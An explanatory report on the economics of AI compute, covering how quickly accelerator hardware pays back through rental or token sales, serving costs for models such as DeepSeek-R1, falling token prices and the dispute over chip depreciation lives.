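# Payback Periods and Unit Economics of AI Compute: Can Inference Revenue Fund Rapid Expansion?

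## How payback on AI hardware is calculated

Accelerators are chips built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A company has to pay for these chips, and for the buildings and power lines around them, before any customer can use them. Customers then pay in small amounts, either through a monthly chatbot subscription or at a price per million tokens, the small pieces of text used to measure a model's input and output. They are paying for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Training, the computation that produces the model, uses the same kinds of chips.

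The payback period of AI hardware is the time it takes to earn enough cash, after running costs, to cover its upfront cost. If that takes a year or two, inference revenue can buy much of the next round of hardware. If it takes five years and the chips last five years, no cash is left over for expansion, so lenders or shareholders have to fund it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The projection for 2026 is more than $800 billion, which would for the first time exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before capital expenditure.

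### From the customer's dollar to the chip maker

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) sorts the industry into three overlapping groups. Hardware vendors such as Nvidia design and sell the equipment. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services own data centers and rent out the computing capacity. AI labs train models and sell the models' output. Several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their computing capacity.

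*Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates how revenue is divided, in dollars per watt of computing power per year. A company that serves a model bills its customers about $15 and pays about $9 of that to a cloud operator for the use of chips. The operator pays about $2 to the owner of the building, who pays about $0.80 for electricity. Out of each dollar customers pay, the model company therefore keeps about 40 cents and the operator about 47, from which the operator has to recover the price of chips it bought long before. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, combined company filings with modelled figures and warned of meaningful error. The model company in the example also pays nothing for training.

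Each company in the AI hardware chain faces a different payback question. A chip maker is paid when it sells the chip, but orders must continue long enough to cover its design costs and, for the manufacturers behind it, factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. A cloud operator needs years of rent to recover its spending, and the data center's landlord needs a tenant for even longer. A model company may have bought no hardware, in which case the question is whether its revenue will cover the rent it has promised to pay.

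Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's expansion is financed. A separate company borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Developers borrow to build the data centers and lease them to Fluidstack, an operator that supplies the capacity to Anthropic. At one site, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent only as each building is delivered.

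Higher rents shorten the payback period for the cloud operator, which collects them, and lengthen it for the model company, which pays them. In *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, 李 reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that Morgan Stanley estimates the yearly return on invested capital at about 31% for renting out GPUs, up to 46% for selling model output from one's own hardware, and about 25% for selling it from rented hardware. A claim that "AI hardware pays back quickly" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose hardware and whose revenue it refers to.

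### What goes into the sum

When earnings are the same every year, the formula is a single division:

**Payback period = outlay ÷ yearly cash after running costs**

The outlay is everything the owner must buy before the first sale. For a 200-megawatt campus, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $5.6 billion for computing equipment (mostly accelerator servers, plus networking and storage), $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for substations and other power infrastructure. The total is $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per gigawatt. A payback calculation that divides the price of the computing equipment alone by the revenue of the whole site omits about a third of the outlay.

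Running costs are electricity, staff, maintenance, network charges and, where the operator leases its building, rent. An operator that owns its building counts it in the outlay instead. Either method is correct provided the building is counted exactly once. Electricity includes power for cooling and other overheads. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) gives the ratio of a facility's total power to its computing power as 1.1 at some of the largest sites and 1.56 on average worldwide.

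The yearly cost of running an AI data center is small compared with the cost of building it. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to operate. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, the manufacturer Foxconn expects a yearly electricity bill of $1.3 billion and hardware depreciation of six times that, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Cheap power shortens the payback period, but the equipment's purchase price and rental rate affect it far more.

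Payback estimates differ mainly in the rent they assume. Carpinelli and colleagues worked through the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. The rack costs about $3 million, and land, building, electrical systems, cooling and other items bring the outlay to $4.5 million. Running it costs about $190,000 a year, of which $105,000 is electricity. In October 2025, three cloud providers quoted on-demand prices (charged by the hour, with no long contract) equivalent to between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Simple division gives a payback of five to eight months. They settle on roughly one year because their figures leave out idle hours, failed chips, company overheads and the discounts customers get for signing long contracts. They argue that these omissions should not change the estimate radically.

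The discounts, at least, can change the payback period a lot. Tunguz calculates that CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, earned about $9 million per megawatt per year across its fleet in the third quarter of 2026. Its chief executive said new contracts of four or five years brought in $20–25 million, and that the company was also selling capacity at more than $40 million. With an outlay of $41 million per megawatt and annual running costs of about $1 million, payback takes about one year at the highest rent, two on the new long contracts, and five at the fleet average. The five-year figure overstates CoreWeave's payback period because its fleet includes older and cheaper chips. Still, the same equipment can have a payback of one year or several depending on the price used, and the on-demand price is usually the easiest to find.

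### A worked example

A hypothetical asset, such as a server or an entire data center, costs 100, earns 40 a year after running costs, and lasts five years.

Its payback period is 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5 years. Over its life it earns 200, so the total surplus is 100.

The internal rate of return (IRR) takes timing into account as well. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because its owner could have put it to use in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 40 received a year from now is worth 40 ÷ 1.10, or 36.4. The IRR is the discount rate at which all of an asset's future cash is worth exactly its purchase price. Here it is the value of *r* that solves

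100 = 40/(1+*r*) + 40/(1+*r*)² + 40/(1+*r*)³ + 40/(1+*r*)⁴ + 40/(1+*r*)⁵

There is no simple way to solve for *r* directly, so we try different values. The right-hand side is 107.6 when *r* is 25% and 97.4 when *r* is 30%. The two sides are equal when *r* is about 28.6%.

Steady earnings are an optimistic assumption for a computer chip, because newer chips do the same work for less and owners of older ones may have to cut their prices. Suppose the asset still earns 40 in its first year, but its earnings then fall by 25% each year.

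| Year | Steady earnings | Total so far | Falling earnings | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 22.5 | 92.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 16.9 | 109.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 12.7 | 122.0 |

OpenStax's *Evaluate the Payback and Accounting Rate of Return in Capital Investment Decisions* gives the textbook method for uneven earnings, which is adding each year's earnings until the total reaches the outlay and counting only the fraction of the last year needed to get there. After three years, earnings are 7.5 short of the outlay, and the fourth year brings 16.9, so payback takes about 3.4 years. That is less than a year longer than before, but the surplus has dropped from 100 to 22 and the IRR from 28.6% to about 8.8%.

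### What the payback period leaves out

That gap exists partly because the formula leaves out earnings after the payback date. Saylor Academy's *The Payback Method* notes that the method generally ignores long-term profitability. An asset that cost 100, earned 40 a year and broke down after exactly two and a half years would have the same payback period as the steady asset above, but its owner would have made no profit. This omission is serious for accelerators because how long they keep earning is disputed.

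The formula also leaves out the cost of capital. If the owner's lenders and shareholders require 10% a year, the steady asset's future cash is worth 151.6 today, well above its price. The future cash from the version with falling earnings is worth 97.4, slightly less than its price, so it is a poor purchase even though it pays back in under three and a half years. The usual rule, according to OpenStax, is to accept a project only if its internal rate of return (IRR) exceeds the firm's cost of attracting capital.

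Analysts sometimes instead calculate how much an asset must earn each year to cover its price and the cost of the capital tied up in it. At a 10% cost of capital, the invented asset must earn 26.4 a year, and it brings in 40. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, made this kind of calculation for a one-gigawatt data center, including its running costs, and arrived at about $8.5 billion a year. The figure falls to about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and rises to about $13 billion if it lasts three.

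Payback also depends on the delay between paying for hardware and switching it on. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company typically spends cash 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component. If the steady asset sits idle for its first year and then earns 40 a year for five years, payback moves from 2.5 to 3.5 years after the purchase and the IRR falls from 28.6% to about 20%. With falling earnings, the same delay can prevent payback altogether. Market prices keep falling while the building waits for its power connection, so the asset would earn 30 rather than 40 in its first year of operation. Its earnings over five years would total 91.5, so it would never recover its cost of 100.

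Van Nieuwerburgh noted in an earlier draft of the same study that developers can wait several years to secure grid capacity, transmission access and permits. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimated the cost of chips left idle by such waits, using a GPU rental price of $2.40 an hour. In one scenario, raising the value of an idle chip-hour from $1 to $4 increased the adjusted cost of electricity from about $0.62 to about $1.85 per kilowatt-hour. In the paper's gas-powered scenarios, varying gas prices across the whole assumed range changed the cost by less than 30% in either direction. On these numbers, paying much more for power that arrives sooner can be rational.

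### Profit, margin and cash

Payback is calculated for a single asset, from the cash it brings in. The figures companies report cover the whole business and measure other things, and people often confuse these measures when arguing about AI spending.

Suppose the example asset's 40 a year is revenue of 50 minus running costs of 10. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If the company counts only running costs, its gross margin is 80%. It may also count depreciation, the part of an asset's cost that the accounts charge to each year of its useful life. Spreading the price of 100 over five years adds a cost of 20 a year, which lowers the gross margin to 40% even though the business is the same. Companies differ on which computing costs they include, so two reported margins may not be comparable.

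Accounting profit, or net income, is what remains after every expense, including depreciation, research, interest and tax. Before research, interest and tax, the asset contributes 20 a year to profit and 40 to cash. The two differ because depreciation is an expense but not a payment, so a cash flow statement adds it back, as FINRA's *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities* explains. In the year of purchase, profit exceeds cash flow instead, because the full 100 is paid but only a fraction of it is deducted from profit.

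CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2026, cited by Tunguz, show how much the measures can differ. The company reported adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $2.26 billion on revenue of $3.66 billion, a margin of 62%. Depreciation and amortization came to $1.89 billion and net interest to $846 million. The company had a net loss of $709 million for the quarter.

Operating cash flow excludes equipment purchases, which a sample statement from the US securities regulator, the SEC, lists under investing activities. Free cash flow accounts for them because it is operating cash flow minus capex. According to SEC staff guidance reproduced in Deloitte's *Presentation of Free Cash Flow*, the term has no uniform definition, so readers may want to check what a given company has subtracted.

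A growing company can have a healthy gross margin but negative free cash flow. For example, a hypothetical company starts with one asset and doubles its fleet each year for three years. New assets begin earning the year after purchase, and the company has no overheads, interest or tax.

| Year | Assets running | Revenue | Gross margin after depreciation | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
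|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 40% | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 40% | 80 | 200 | −120 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 40% | 160 | 400 | −240 |
| 4 | 8 | 400 | 40% | 320 | 0 | 320 |

Every asset here pays back in two and a half years of operation, yet the company burns more cash each year until it stops buying. Negative free cash flow therefore doesn't show whether the hardware is a good or bad investment. If the four assets bought in year 3 earned half as much as the others, the first three rows of the table would be the same.

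Amazon's 2025 figures fit this pattern. In its fourth-quarter results, Amazon reported that operating cash flow had risen 20% to $139.5 billion over the year, while free cash flow had fallen from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion, mainly because of spending on AI. Chang (2026) reported in *AI's payback math* that by mid-2026, free cash flow over the previous twelve months had turned negative, in a quarter when results beat market expectations by a wide margin. Jassy had argued in his letter that free cash flow and returns on these investments become "quite attractive a couple years after being in service". He may well be right, and Amazon went through a similar cycle when it first built its cloud business, but outsiders can't confirm it until revenue from the new capacity arrives.

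### Why training complicates the sum

In the example so far, every chip earns money from the day it is switched on. But a chip that a model company uses for training earns nothing until the company finishes the model and sells access to it. Suppose the company buys two of the invented assets, trains on one and serves customers from the other. It has spent 200 and earns 40 a year, so payback takes five years and the surplus is zero. More generally, if a share *s* of the hardware goes to training, the payback period becomes 2.5 ÷ (1 − *s*) years. With a quarter of the chips on training, payback takes 3.3 years.

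Without the training chips, the company would have no model of its own to sell, and the serving chips might earn only what anyone can charge for running a freely available one. The 40 a year therefore depends on both sets of chips, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them. One approach treats a trained model as an asset, with an upfront cost and a useful life that ends when a better model replaces it. National accounts tend to use this approach. In an example from Carpinelli and colleagues, OpenAI training a model on Amazon's cloud counts as investment in intellectual property. Another approach treats training as a running cost, on the grounds that a company that stopped training would soon lose its customers. The second approach seems more accurate for a lab that releases new models every few months.

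Many calculations of inference economics leave out the cost of training. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hourly cost of a GPU from depreciation, power and maintenance, and explicitly excludes training. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to run an existing model. For a company that trains its own models, the same calculation would show whether the next inference chip is worth buying, but not whether the business as a whole recovers its spending. Revenue per dollar of compute is a better measure of that, because it divides a company's revenue by its entire computing bill, including training.

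The cloud operator receives the same rent whether its tenant uses the hardware to train models or to serve them. The operator's payback can look excellent even when the tenant's does not, as long as the tenant finds money elsewhere to pay the rent.

Even chips used only for inference may bring in less revenue than their activity suggests. Bajarin (2026) points out in *The Inference Payback* that free consumer queries, discounted batch jobs and internal tests all use computing capacity, but only some of the tokens they generate bring in revenue. A data center can therefore have high utilization, with nearly all its available chip hours in use, and still pay back slowly. If 30% of the work on the invented asset were free, its revenue would fall from 50 to 35 while its running costs stayed at 10. It would then earn 25 a year instead of 40 and take four years to pay back.

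## One server: from chip price to the cost of a token

Cloud companies commonly buy accelerators in servers of eight, and one server is the smallest unit for which a purchase price and a rental price are both easy to find. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) prices a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips at $350,000. It spreads that over two years of continuous operation (17,520 hours), which comes to $20 an hour. It also assumes the server draws 5 kilowatts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, which adds $1 an hour for electricity. The total is $21 an hour, or about $2.60 per chip.

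The $21 figure depends mostly on the choice to spread the server's price over two years. An owner who charged that much and never had an idle hour would recover the purchase price in exactly two years. Spread over five years, the same server costs $9 an hour, or $1.12 per chip. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, from a benchmark series by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a similar figure of $1.17 for a large cloud operator. Yuan and Long's formula also omits data center space, repairs, staff and idle hours, all of which matter to an owner who rents the server out.

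### Renting the server out

For a rented server, the cash earned each year is:

**Yearly cash = chips × 8,760 hours × utilization × hourly price − running costs**

Suppose running costs are $35,000 a year, a tenth of the purchase price. Tunguz estimates that operators pay their landlords about $2 per watt per year, electricity included, which comes to $20,000 for a server that needs 10 kilowatts at its peak. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts maintenance at 3% of the purchase price per year, or $10,500. That leaves $4,500 for staff and network charges, so $35,000 is probably low.

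If the owner sells 80% of the available hours, eight chips supply 56,064 chip-hours a year. At $3 an hour they bring in $168,192, which leaves $133,192 after running costs, and the server pays for itself in 2.6 years. At $2 an hour, $77,128 is left after running costs and payback takes 4.5 years.

The B300 is a much newer Nvidia chip. Exxact lists a server with eight of them from $456,236 (*TensorEX 8U HGX B300 Server*). If the server draws 10 kilowatts, Yuan and Long's formula gives a cost of about $28 an hour, or $3.50 per chip. DataPacket rents out the same kind of server from $40,228 a month, or $6.89 per chip-hour (*NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)*). Short-term prices can be much higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied rent of $10.85 per chip-hour for late November.

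The table shows payback in years for both servers. Running costs are again a tenth of the purchase price.

| Server and hourly price per chip | 60% of hours sold | 80% sold | 95% sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| H100 at $3.00 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| H100 at $4.00 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| B300 at $3.00 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| B300 at $6.89 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| B300 at $10.85 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

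Revenue depends on price multiplied by utilization, so selling 60% of the hours at $4 earns as much as selling 80% at $3. Payback lengthens faster than the price falls because running costs stay the same. When the H100's hourly price drops by a third, from $3 to $2, payback at 80% utilization takes 73% longer.

At late 2026 prices, few buyers would choose a new H100 server at $350,000. A B300 server costs 30% more, but DataPacket's quoted rental price for the B300 is two and a half times the $2.74 per hour that H100 renters were paying in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 per hour. At 80% utilization, an H100 owner would expect payback in 2.1 years based on the advertised price, or 3.0 years based on the transaction price.

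The short B300 paybacks depend on today's rent lasting until the server has paid for itself. They also leave out the network between servers and use Exxact's price for the most basic configuration. Customers who sign longer contracts seem less willing to pay today's rent. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing the data firm Silicon Data, reports that the spot rent of the B200, which is closely related to the B300, rose 28% between May and November 2026, while the price of a 24-month contract rose only 14%. Some customers may expect rents to fall within two years. If B300 rents fell to $3, a server bought then would take 3.7 years to pay for itself.

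### Selling tokens instead of hours

An owner can also run a model on the server and sell the tokens. Hourly revenue is then the number of tokens sold per hour times the price per token. The rental calculation needed only the number of chips, but the number of tokens eight chips produce can vary by a factor of 80 depending on how many people use the server at once.

A language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch from memory the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced. For a single user, fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. But once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use that parameter for many users' requests in almost no extra time. Serving many requests together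 is called batching.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with a simple formula for a model on one chip:

**Time per step = the larger of (*p* × *N* ÷ *B*) and (2 × *N* × *b* ÷ *C*)**

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *B* is the chip's memory bandwidth, *C* is the number of operations the chip performs per second, and *b* is the number of requests in the batch. The first term is the time spent fetching the parameters, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. Each step produces one token per request, so the chip time per token is the step time divided by *b*.

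A hypothetical model with 30 billion one-byte parameters runs on an H100 that rents for $2 an hour. Each step reads all the parameters from memory at 3.3 terabytes per second, which takes about 9 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets 110 tokens per second, at a cost of about $5 per million tokens. With a hundred users, a step still takes 9 milliseconds, so each user still gets 110 tokens per second, and the cost falls to 5 cents per million. At about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, and the cost is below 2 cents. Beyond that point, more users slow everyone down without making tokens any cheaper.

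Real servers gain less from batching. *Beyond Benchmarks* timed a 32-billion-parameter medical model on two older chips as it answered 2,993 requests. With 8 requests running at a time, the whole set took 23 minutes and cost $0.61. With 128 at a time, it took about 6 minutes and cost $0.17, but each answer slowed from 31 tokens per second to 7.

Long conversations weaken the effect further. The chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation and reads them again for each new one. Each conversation has its own stored results, so users can't share this reading as they share the reading of the model's parameters. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, with 100,000 tokens of context, reading the stored results alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens with an H100 at $2 an hour, however large the batch. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses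 what it stores and reads about a sixth as much.

### DeepSeek-R1 on 8 chips and on 96

Yuan and Long apply their $21 an hour to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3. It has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the smallest practical deployment is a full server of eight.

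| Deployment | Output tokens per second | Million tokens per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips, 16 users | 270 | 0.98 | $21 | about $21 |
| 8 chips, 100 users | 620 | 2.23 | $21 | $9.41 |
| 96 chips, saturated | 267,600 | 963 | $252 | $0.26 |

R1 needs so many users because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers has 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only 8 of them. When a hundred users each generate a token, an average expert receives about three, so the chip fetches many parameters but does little computation with them. Yuan and Long estimate that about 148 simultaneous users would fully occupy an H100 running an ordinary model, but that R1 would need about 4,700. An eight-chip server has memory for only about 2,200 conversations. On a large cluster, each chip holds only a few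 experts and receives tokens for them from thousands of users.

The $0.26 understates the full cost of an answer because it excludes the servers that process prompts. The throughput behind it comes from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of the serving software SGLang. They measured text generation on nine servers, with prompts of 2,000 tokens, and assumed unlimited capacity elsewhere to process those prompts. If nine of the twelve servers in the cluster generated text and the other three processed prompts, the cost would be about $0.35. LMSYS reported $0.20, which corresponds to a chip price of $2 an hour.

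The $21, on the other hand, is more than a small installation has to pay. LMSYS's optimized system was 5.2 times faster than a plainer setup it also tested, which split the model across pairs of servers. Combining that ratio with Yuan and Long's hourly cost gives about $1.36 per million tokens for the plainer setup. Much of the difference between $21 and $0.26 therefore comes from having enough users and good software, and only part of it from the large cluster. Yuan and Long also argue for a rival chip made by Skymizer, whose chief executive they thank for help with its prices and specifications. They estimate its cost at about $12 per million tokens, and GPUs compare badly when a server has 16 users.

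Even so, the number of users can decide whether the hardware ever pays for itself. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. At that price, excluding input revenue, the server with 16 users would earn about $19,000 a year running nonstop, which is less than its running costs. If the 96-chip cluster used a quarter of its servers for prompts and sold 80% of its capacity, each server would earn about $920,000 a year and pay for itself in under five months. To earn that much, the cluster's owner would have to spend $4.2 million on servers and find thousands of simultaneous users.

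### Speed per user against cost per token

A company can also give each user faster answers at a higher cost per token. It can run smaller batches, so that fewer users share each fetch, or spread the model over more chips, so that each chip has less to fetch. The second method soon reaches a limit because the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model. Erdil finds that for short conversations, this communication delay limits a model's speed more than memory bandwidth does. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes answers slower.

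With H100s at $2 an hour, Erdil's full model gives DeepSeek-V3 a top speed of 215 tokens per second if cost is ignored. A more commercial choice is 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million tokens. To find that point, he assumes that customers value a token in proportion to some power of its speed and pick the offer with the most value per dollar. The $1.10 figure uses a power of 4. A power of about 3 matched market data from 2024, which would mean customers valued tokens about eight times as much when they arrived twice as fast. The model's figures are theoretical and assume an almost ideal setup.

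SemiAnalysis has measured the same trade-off on real hardware, using R1 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The B300 figures, from its *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, are a large operator's costs per million tokens and are not directly comparable with the output-only costs above.

| Tokens per second for each user | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $2.81 | $0.28 |
| 50 | $4.38 | $0.35 |
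| 75 | $6.57 | $0.43 |
| 100 | $12.64 | $0.51 |
| 200 | not reached | $1.06 |

Raising the speed from 30 to 100 tokens per second multiplies the cost per token by 4.5 on the H100 but only by 1.8 on the B300. At 50 tokens per second, a B300 costs its owner about twice as much per hour as an H100 and produces 24 times as many tokens. Part of that difference comes from newer software, since the H100 tests date from February 2026 and the B300 tests ran until July.

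Faster links between chips help most when each user receives tokens quickly, as Erdil's analysis would suggest. SemiAnalysis compared B300 servers with GB300 racks, which connect 72 chips of the same generation. Each chip in the rack produced 1.9 times as many tokens as a chip in the server at 73 tokens per second per user, and 3.7 times as many at 126.

Outsiders can't do this calculation properly for the leading closed models because their makers don't publish the designs. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, guessed the dimensions of the largest models of 2025 and assumed a chip cost of $10,000 a year. This gave a cost of $1–2 per million output tokens, and operating costs might add 50–100%. Press also assumed that each chip performs 300 trillion useful operations per second, a rate that chips generating text reach only with very large batches.

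### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

In early March 2025, DeepSeek published the cost of serving its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours. It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The Decoder reported that the company assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a daily cost of $87,072.

DeepSeek reported 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens for the day, in an account that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces almost word for word. For 342 billion of the input tokens, the system could reuse stored results from earlier requests. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists R1's prices per million tokens as $0.14 for reused input, $0.55 for new input and $2.19 for output. At those prices, the day's reused input was worth about $48,000, the new input $146,000 and the output $368,000.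 DeepSeek gave the total as $562,027, which is 6.5 times the cost.

DeepSeek reported this as a profit of 545% of cost, which would be a margin of about 85% of revenue. Dividing the whole cost, including prompt processing, by the number of output tokens gives $0.52 per million. That is twice Yuan and Long's $0.26, even though DeepSeek assumed a lower chip rent. Because the DeepSeek figure comes from real traffic, it is probably the better guide to what a large operator paid in early 2025. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, which is slow compared with the speeds in the table above.

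The revenue was theoretical, and The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reported that the company said its actual revenue was substantially lower. Many of the tokens came from V3, which was cheaper than R1. The website and app were free, and customers of the paid service got a discount at night. DeepSeek never said how much it collected, but 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the assumed rent. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* noted that the costs also excluded research and training.

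At night, when demand was low, DeepSeek moved servers from inference to research and training. This kept the cost down, because the $87,072 covers only the hours in which the servers were serving users. A company with no other use for its chips at night would have to pay for them around the clock.

Throughput has risen a lot since then. In June 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reported 7,583 output tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's next generation, 2.7 times the H100 result. Better software has also raised the output of chips already installed. The vLLM team, which develops another open-source serving system, reported raising an H200's output from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second. Gains can be much larger just after a new model comes out. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips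 within 26 days of its launch, though it had barely worked on them at first.

By September 2026, much of the traffic came from AI agents, which send long, repetitive prompts over many turns. vLLM (2026) measured up to 130,000 tokens per second per chip on this kind of work with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That figure isn't comparable to the 2,200 above, because it includes input as well as output tokens and the system can reuse much of its earlier work when prompts repeat. The same post estimated that Anthropic's price for Opus 5 was 14.6 to 106 times the cost of serving three open models. The costs and the price are for different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about Anthropic's margin.

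### When cheaper tokens mean less revenue per chip

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023. Less than two years later, DeepSeek offered R1, a stronger model, for $2.19. Better model design accounts for part of the fall. Erdil estimates that, on the same H100s, GPT-4 would cost $4.53 per million tokens at 61 tokens per second, compared with $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 at nearly twice the speed. (OpenAI never published GPT-4's design, so he relied on an outside report.) Newer chips, better software and thinner margins also contributed.

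A chip's hourly revenue is the number of tokens it sells per hour times the price per token. If the price falls by 60%, the chip must sell 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Suppose the tokens from a B300 server bring in $6.89 per chip-hour, the same as the rental quote, and the server pays back in 1.3 years at 80% utilization. If the token price falls by 60% before the first sale and nothing else changes, payback takes 4.2 years. If software improvements also raise throughput by 47%, as they did for vLLM on the H200, payback takes 2.5 years.

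The figures for 2026 suggest that revenue per chip can rise while tokens get cheaper. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in November that the cost of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, and that this had increased demand for computing. It also reported that B300 rents were more than 60% higher than at launch. The article is machine-written, so its exact numbers should be treated with some caution, but Silicon Data's figures also show B200 rents rising over those months. However, model companies pay those rents and may have earned less per chip over the same period.

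Buyers also switch to better models, which may generate far more tokens per task. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested three versions of one company's medical model on the same 2,993 requests. Version 2.7 scored 65.5 and cost $0.36 to run. Version 3.0, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 69.6, produced ten times as many output tokens and cost $3.47. Customers who moved from version 2.7 to 3.0 would have needed almost ten times as much computing for the same work. Version 3.5 scored 76.2 and cost $0.34. If customers were content with that score, the company serving them would need far fewer chips than for version 3.0, unless they gave the model more work.

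Falling token prices hurt a chip's owner when throughput improves mainly on other hardware. Suppose competition pushed the price of R1's tokens down to $0.35 per million, their cost on a B300 at 50 tokens per second. An H100 doing the same job would earn about 9 cents an hour, less than the 12.5 cents of electricity it uses under Yuan and Long's assumptions. H100s nevertheless rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. Their customers may have been running smaller models or accepting slower answers, and newer chips were in short supply. If newer chips became plentiful while demand grew slowly, H100 rents would probably fall a long way.

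If revenue per chip holds steady, payback takes longer when chips cost more. Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, sells for up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware, or about $122,000 for each of its 72 chips. The B300 server costs $57,000 per chip and the H100 server $44,000, though the rack's price also includes networking and about $1 million of storage. If annual running costs are a tenth of the purchase price and 80% of the hours are sold, an H100 has to earn $3.75 an hour to pay back in two years, and a Vera Rubin chip about $10.50.

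## The dispute over how long AI chips keep earning

A server that takes three years to pay back is a good purchase if customers keep renting it for six, but it only breaks even if they stop after three. Nobody knows in advance how long a new chip will earn money, so owners have to estimate its useful life, the period over which their accounts spread its cost.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the largest technology companies of depreciating their equipment over too many years. In a post on X, reproduced in Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*, he argued that Nvidia's products have a cycle of two to three years, yet the companies buying them had lengthened the useful lives they assume for their equipment. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation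 by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* reports his estimates that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its profit by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

### What a longer life does to profit and cash

Suppose a company pays $100 billion for chips that earn $40 billion a year after running costs. Depreciation is $16.7 billion a year over a six-year life, or $33.3 billion a year over a three-year life and zero after that.

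| $ billion | Cash earned | Profit with a six-year life | Profit with a three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of years 1–3 | 40 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Each of years 4–6 | 40 | 23.3 | 40 |
| Six-year total | 240 | 140 | 140 |

The company collects the same cash in both cases, and the chips pay back their cost in two and a half years. The longer life only makes profit appear earlier.

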